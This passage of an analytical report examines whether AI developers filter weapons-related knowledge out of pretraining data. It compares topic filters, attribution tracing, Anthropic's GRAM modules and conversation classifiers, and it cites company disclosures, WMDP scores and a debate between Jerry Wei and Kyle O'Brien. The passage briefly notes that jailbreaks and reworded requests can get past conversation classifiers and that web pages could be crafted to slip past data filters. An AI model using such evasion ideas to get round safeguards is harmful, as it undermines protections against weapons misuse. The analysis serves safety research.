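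Models this small would learn too little biology for WMDP to measure, which is another reason to use common, harmless facts. Because larger models learn a fact from fewer statements of it, the researchers would have to repeat the test at two or three model sizes to see whether any advantage of tracing shrinks as models grow.

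## What developers and safety researchers have chosen

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all filter their training text, and their publications on removing weapons knowledge describe filtering by subject. Researchers at Anthropic have said they would like to try attribution, but none of the three companies mentions it when describing the training data of its released models. Those descriptions are only a few sentences each, so a company could be using attribution without having said so.

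### What the companies disclose

OpenAI's clearest statement about filtering concerns gpt-oss, a model it released openly in August 2025. According to Fortune (2025), the company wrote in the model card that it had filtered harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, out of the pretraining data. It reused the filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material from GPT-4o, an earlier model whose parameters it never released. This reuse suggests that OpenAI was already filtering by topic before O'Brien and colleagues published their experiment.

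OpenAI says less about GPT-6 Astra, a far more capable model that it released in September 2026 and the first it has rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. The training data section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions reducing only personal information. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a form for the EU's AI Act, adds that the company filtered the text for "quality and safety", but names possible methods, such as keyword rules and classifiers, only for illegal content. A virology paper can be both hazardous and legal, so readers can't tell whether OpenAI used anything like the gpt-oss filter on Astra's training data.

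Anthropic is equally brief about Claude Opus 5, which it released in July 2026. The *System Card* (2026) lists "deduplication and classification" among the company's methods of cleaning and filtering data. Classification could mean a filter for weapons knowledge or one for spam. Anthropic's EU form, the *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), mentions no filtering except for illegal content.

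Anthropic treats Opus 5 as if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons. It lists its protections against this:

- classifiers that check conversations as they happen
- controls on who is exempt from those checks
- a bug bounty and threat intelligence
- ways of responding quickly to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards
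- security against theft of the model

Data filtering isn't on the list.

Anthropic says that it did not deliberately train Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks and that the model's skill at them probably comes from general improvements. In one test, the model fully succeeded in 131 of 250 attempts to exploit known flaws in the Firefox browser with some of its defences removed. A developer can skip deliberate training and still leave security text in the corpus. But if general programming ability accounts for much of this skill, removing that text might reduce it less than the developer hoped.

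Meta says its protections for Muse Spark, a model it launched in April 2026, start with filtering the pretraining data. At launch, the company attributed the model's strong refusals on biological and chemical weapons partly to this filtering, along with later safety training and safeguards around the model.

Whatever Meta filtered, the model still contains a lot of biology and chemistry knowledge. The table gives WMDP scores from Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*.

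| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 88.4% | 85.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.7% | 81.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.1% | 85.6% |

Meta also tested models on high-risk steps towards a biological weapon. Muse Spark scored 50%, while three openly released models scored 56%, 25% and 29%. Meta judged that, without its other safeguards, Muse Spark probably reached the company's "high risk" level for chemical and biological capabilities.

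Meta hasn't published scores for an unfiltered Muse Spark, and Meta's filter may have targeted material more dangerous than anything in WMDP. Still, a company can truthfully say it filters its pretraining data while its model answers nearly nine in ten WMDP questions correctly. The filtered models in the O'Brien experiment scored about 35% on a harder version of WMDP's biology test.

In August 2025, Stella Biderman complained to Fortune about this vagueness, saying that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic could certainly filter their data in this way, but "who knows if they do it". Biderman is the executive director of EleutherAI, the non-profit laboratory that ran the O'Brien experiment with the UK AI Security Institute. Her complaint still largely holds. None of the companies' descriptions of their 2026 training data gives a blocklist, a threshold, the share of text removed or a comparison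 with an unfiltered model. The most detailed account from a company is still the one Chen and colleagues published five days after her remarks appeared, and it covers experimental models.

The EU form does little to change this. It covers the size of the corpus, its sources, copyright and the removal of illegal content. Anything else about data processing goes in an optional box, which OpenAI and Anthropic both marked as not applicable. A developer can therefore complete the form without mentioning hazardous knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* assesses the evidence on filtering but doesn't require anyone to filter.

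### Anthropic's case against filtering

The fullest explanation of a developer's choice came in 2026 from Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic. He wrote on X that the company had looked into filtering out material on chemical and biological weapons and decided it wasn't the right fit. He acknowledged that nobody can extract knowledge a model doesn't have, even by stealing the model, which is the main attraction of filtering. But removing only text directly about such weapons had relatively small effects on what the models could do, and broader filtering gave mixed results. Wei thought further research could improve on this, but probably only by removing so much biology and chemistry that the models became much less useful to scientists.

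He also expected filtering to matter less as models do more research with tools and rely less on memorized information. Anthropic prefers classifiers that check conversations, partly because it can update them when someone finds a new jailbreak. Wei did not rule out filtering for subjects with little legitimate use, and gave research papers on controlling AI systems as a possible example.

Wei's remark about narrow filtering is the closest thing to a developer's judgment of the idea behind tracing. It is discouraging, but how discouraging depends on why the narrow filter did so little. Suppose a developer deletes the pages about where Carleton College is, and the model still knows where it is. The filter may have missed the cyclist's blog and a hundred posts like it. If so, a method with better recall would help. Or the model may have worked out the answer from everything else it read about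 Minnesota, and in that case even a perfect tracer would fail. Wei gave no figures and did not say how Anthropic chose the text or tested the models, so we can't tell from his account which explanation is right.

The two accounts are compatible, so Anthropic need not have changed its mind. Chen and colleagues reported a 33% reduction on dangerous questions and sounded pleased with it, but a company deciding whether the model could help a weapons maker might well call that a small effect.

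Kyle O'Brien, the lead author of *Deep Ignorance*, replied that the field needed more evidence before deciding for or against filtering. He asked whether Anthropic had used a simple blocklist or a multi-stage filter, and whether it had run these experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones. He also asked whether the tests resembled textbook questions or practical tasks, and how filtering had affected the harmless knowledge most closely related to the dangerous material.

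He asked, among other things, what Anthropic had put in place of the deleted documents. In his own project, replacing deleted documents with extra general biology had prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge. A developer who overlooked this step might blame filtering for a loss caused by training on less biology. O'Brien agreed that simple filtering would struggle to be precise, but argued that too little was publicly known to say how precise it could become.

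O'Brien is right that an unpublished result can't settle the question, especially one without numbers. But his own evidence has some of the gaps he points to. His team used multiple-choice tests on seven-billion-parameter models that knew little biology to begin with. They didn't test whether a filtered model could still help a working virologist, which is the ability Wei worried about removing from models that now have it.

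They disagree less about open models. O'Brien accepted that the harm to science is a fair objection to filtering for a company like Anthropic, which has other safeguards. On EleutherAI's blog, O'Brien and colleagues argue that suppressing knowledge after training could only work where users reach the model through an interface that the developer monitors. Once people can download a model, nobody can check their conversations, so a conversation classifier can't replace filtering. Consistent with this, OpenAI described its biosecurity filter most plainly for a model that anyone can download.

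### One model for scientists and another for everyone else

O'Brien also suggested a way to limit how much filtering would hinder science. A developer could pretrain one model on filtered data, then continue training a copy on the text the filter removed. More than 99% of users would get the filtered model, and biologists who registered in advance would get the copy.

Anthropic raises a related problem in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, where it also calls filtering "a blunt instrument". It objects that filtering produces a single model with fixed abilities. A company that wants one version for a vetted biosecurity laboratory and another for the public would have to train two models, which would be prohibitively expensive for the largest ones. O'Brien's proposal partly answers this, because the two versions would share most of their training, but the company would still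 have to finish and test each one separately.

Anthropic's alternative is GRAM, the modular technique that Roland and colleagues compared with filtering. It adds neurons to every layer of the model and divides them into modules, one for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on a virology paper, it can use its general knowledge to predict the text, but training updates only the virology module. Deleting that module removes most of what the model learned from such papers. With four subjects, one training run gives $2^4 = 16$ versions of the model, because the developer can switch each module on or off.

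Producing the same 16 versions by filtering would require training 16 models or branches. However, Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its released models and says it may never do so. It also concedes that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for either GRAM or filtering to separate.

GRAM doesn't make tracing any more necessary, because the developer still has to label training documents by subject, such as virology. An attribution method could in principle supply narrower labels, and a module for a few hundred traced facts would be less wasteful than one for a whole field. But if the tracer missed a restatement of one of those facts, the general part of the model would learn it, and deleting the module wouldn't remove it.

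### Researchers who want to try attribution

At the end of their 2025 post, Chen and colleagues say they are interested in filtering without a classifier, and suggest using influence functions to find the pretraining examples that contribute most to a model's score on tests of harmful capabilities. This method would start from a set of test questions, so it would trace an ability rather than a single fact. It could miss dangerous material that the tests don't cover.

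Rathi and Radford also propose selecting data by influence, and Quirke and colleagues recommend MAGIC, the most accurate method they tested, for biosecurity filtering. All three teams know the methods well, but none has shown that attribution beats a good topic classifier at removing hazardous knowledge from a pretraining corpus.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave their topic filter a more specific target by adding a list of dangerous names to its trained classifier, so that it also flagged documents in which those names appeared often. This didn't consistently improve the trade-off between removing dangerous knowledge and keeping useful science. The researchers think the classifier was already catching most of the documents that the list would have found. The result may not apply to tracing, which is meant to remove less text, because they used the list only to remove more.

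### Why developers filter by subject

Developers mostly give reasons for relying on something other than data filtering, whether by topic or by fact. Wei cites the harm to science, the spread of tools and the ease of updating a classifier. Opus 5 is an example of how useful easy updates can be. Anthropic gave the model nearly the same cybersecurity safeguards as an earlier one, Claude Fable 5, but decided to let all users search source code for vulnerabilities. It could do this by adjusting a classifier. If it had filtered that knowledge out of the training data, it would have had to train the model further to restore it.

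The companies haven't explained why they don't use attribution in particular, so the likely reasons can only be inferred from how the methods work. Gradient-based attribution would take a lot of computation for OpenAI and Anthropic, which each report training on more than ten trillion tokens of text, and it can't start until a model has been trained on the data. Neither reason rules out tracing with BM25 or embedding search.

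Every kind of tracing requires writing down dangerous facts, and Anthropic's work on nuclear weapons gives some idea of how awkward that could be. According to Anthropic, staff at the US National Nuclear Security Administration spent a year testing Claude models in a secure environment. The agency then gave the company a list of signs that a conversation might be about developing a nuclear weapon. It had to prepare the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could receive.

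Anthropic used the list to build a classifier for conversations, not to filter training data. Signs of a worrying conversation are also much less sensitive than the facts needed to build a weapon. To trace those facts, a developer would have to either get them from a government, which would probably refuse, or send its corpus to people allowed to know them. A topic filter avoids this problem because it needs only subject labels.

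A conversation classifier like this one couldn't simply be used to filter a pretraining corpus either. In a test on several hundred artificial prompts, it caught 94.8% of the worrying ones and wrongly flagged none of the others. The test was too small to rule out a false alarm rate of one in a thousand, which would delete about 410,000 harmless documents from the pretraining corpus that O'Brien and colleagues used. On real conversations, the classifier did flag some that were only about news from the Middle East, much as the biology filter had flagged a basketball tournament. Anthropic could correct those mistakes by looking at several flagged conversations together, but a developer who deletes a document by mistake may not find out until the model has finished training.

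Developers' secrecy makes all of this harder to judge. Biderman attributes it to competition and fear of copyright claims, but that is an outsider's explanation. In its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), Meta says it is withholding the full list of its chemical and biological safeguards because publishing them would weaken them. That makes sense for a classifier that checks conversations, since a user who knows how it works can reword a request to get past it.

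The argument is weaker for data filtering, because a user can't change what a model was trained on. Someone could still write web pages designed to get past the next filter, and a detailed blocklist might point people towards dangerous subjects. But a company could publish how much text it removed, and how a filtered and an unfiltered model compared on the same tests, without helping anyone get past a filter or find dangerous subjects.
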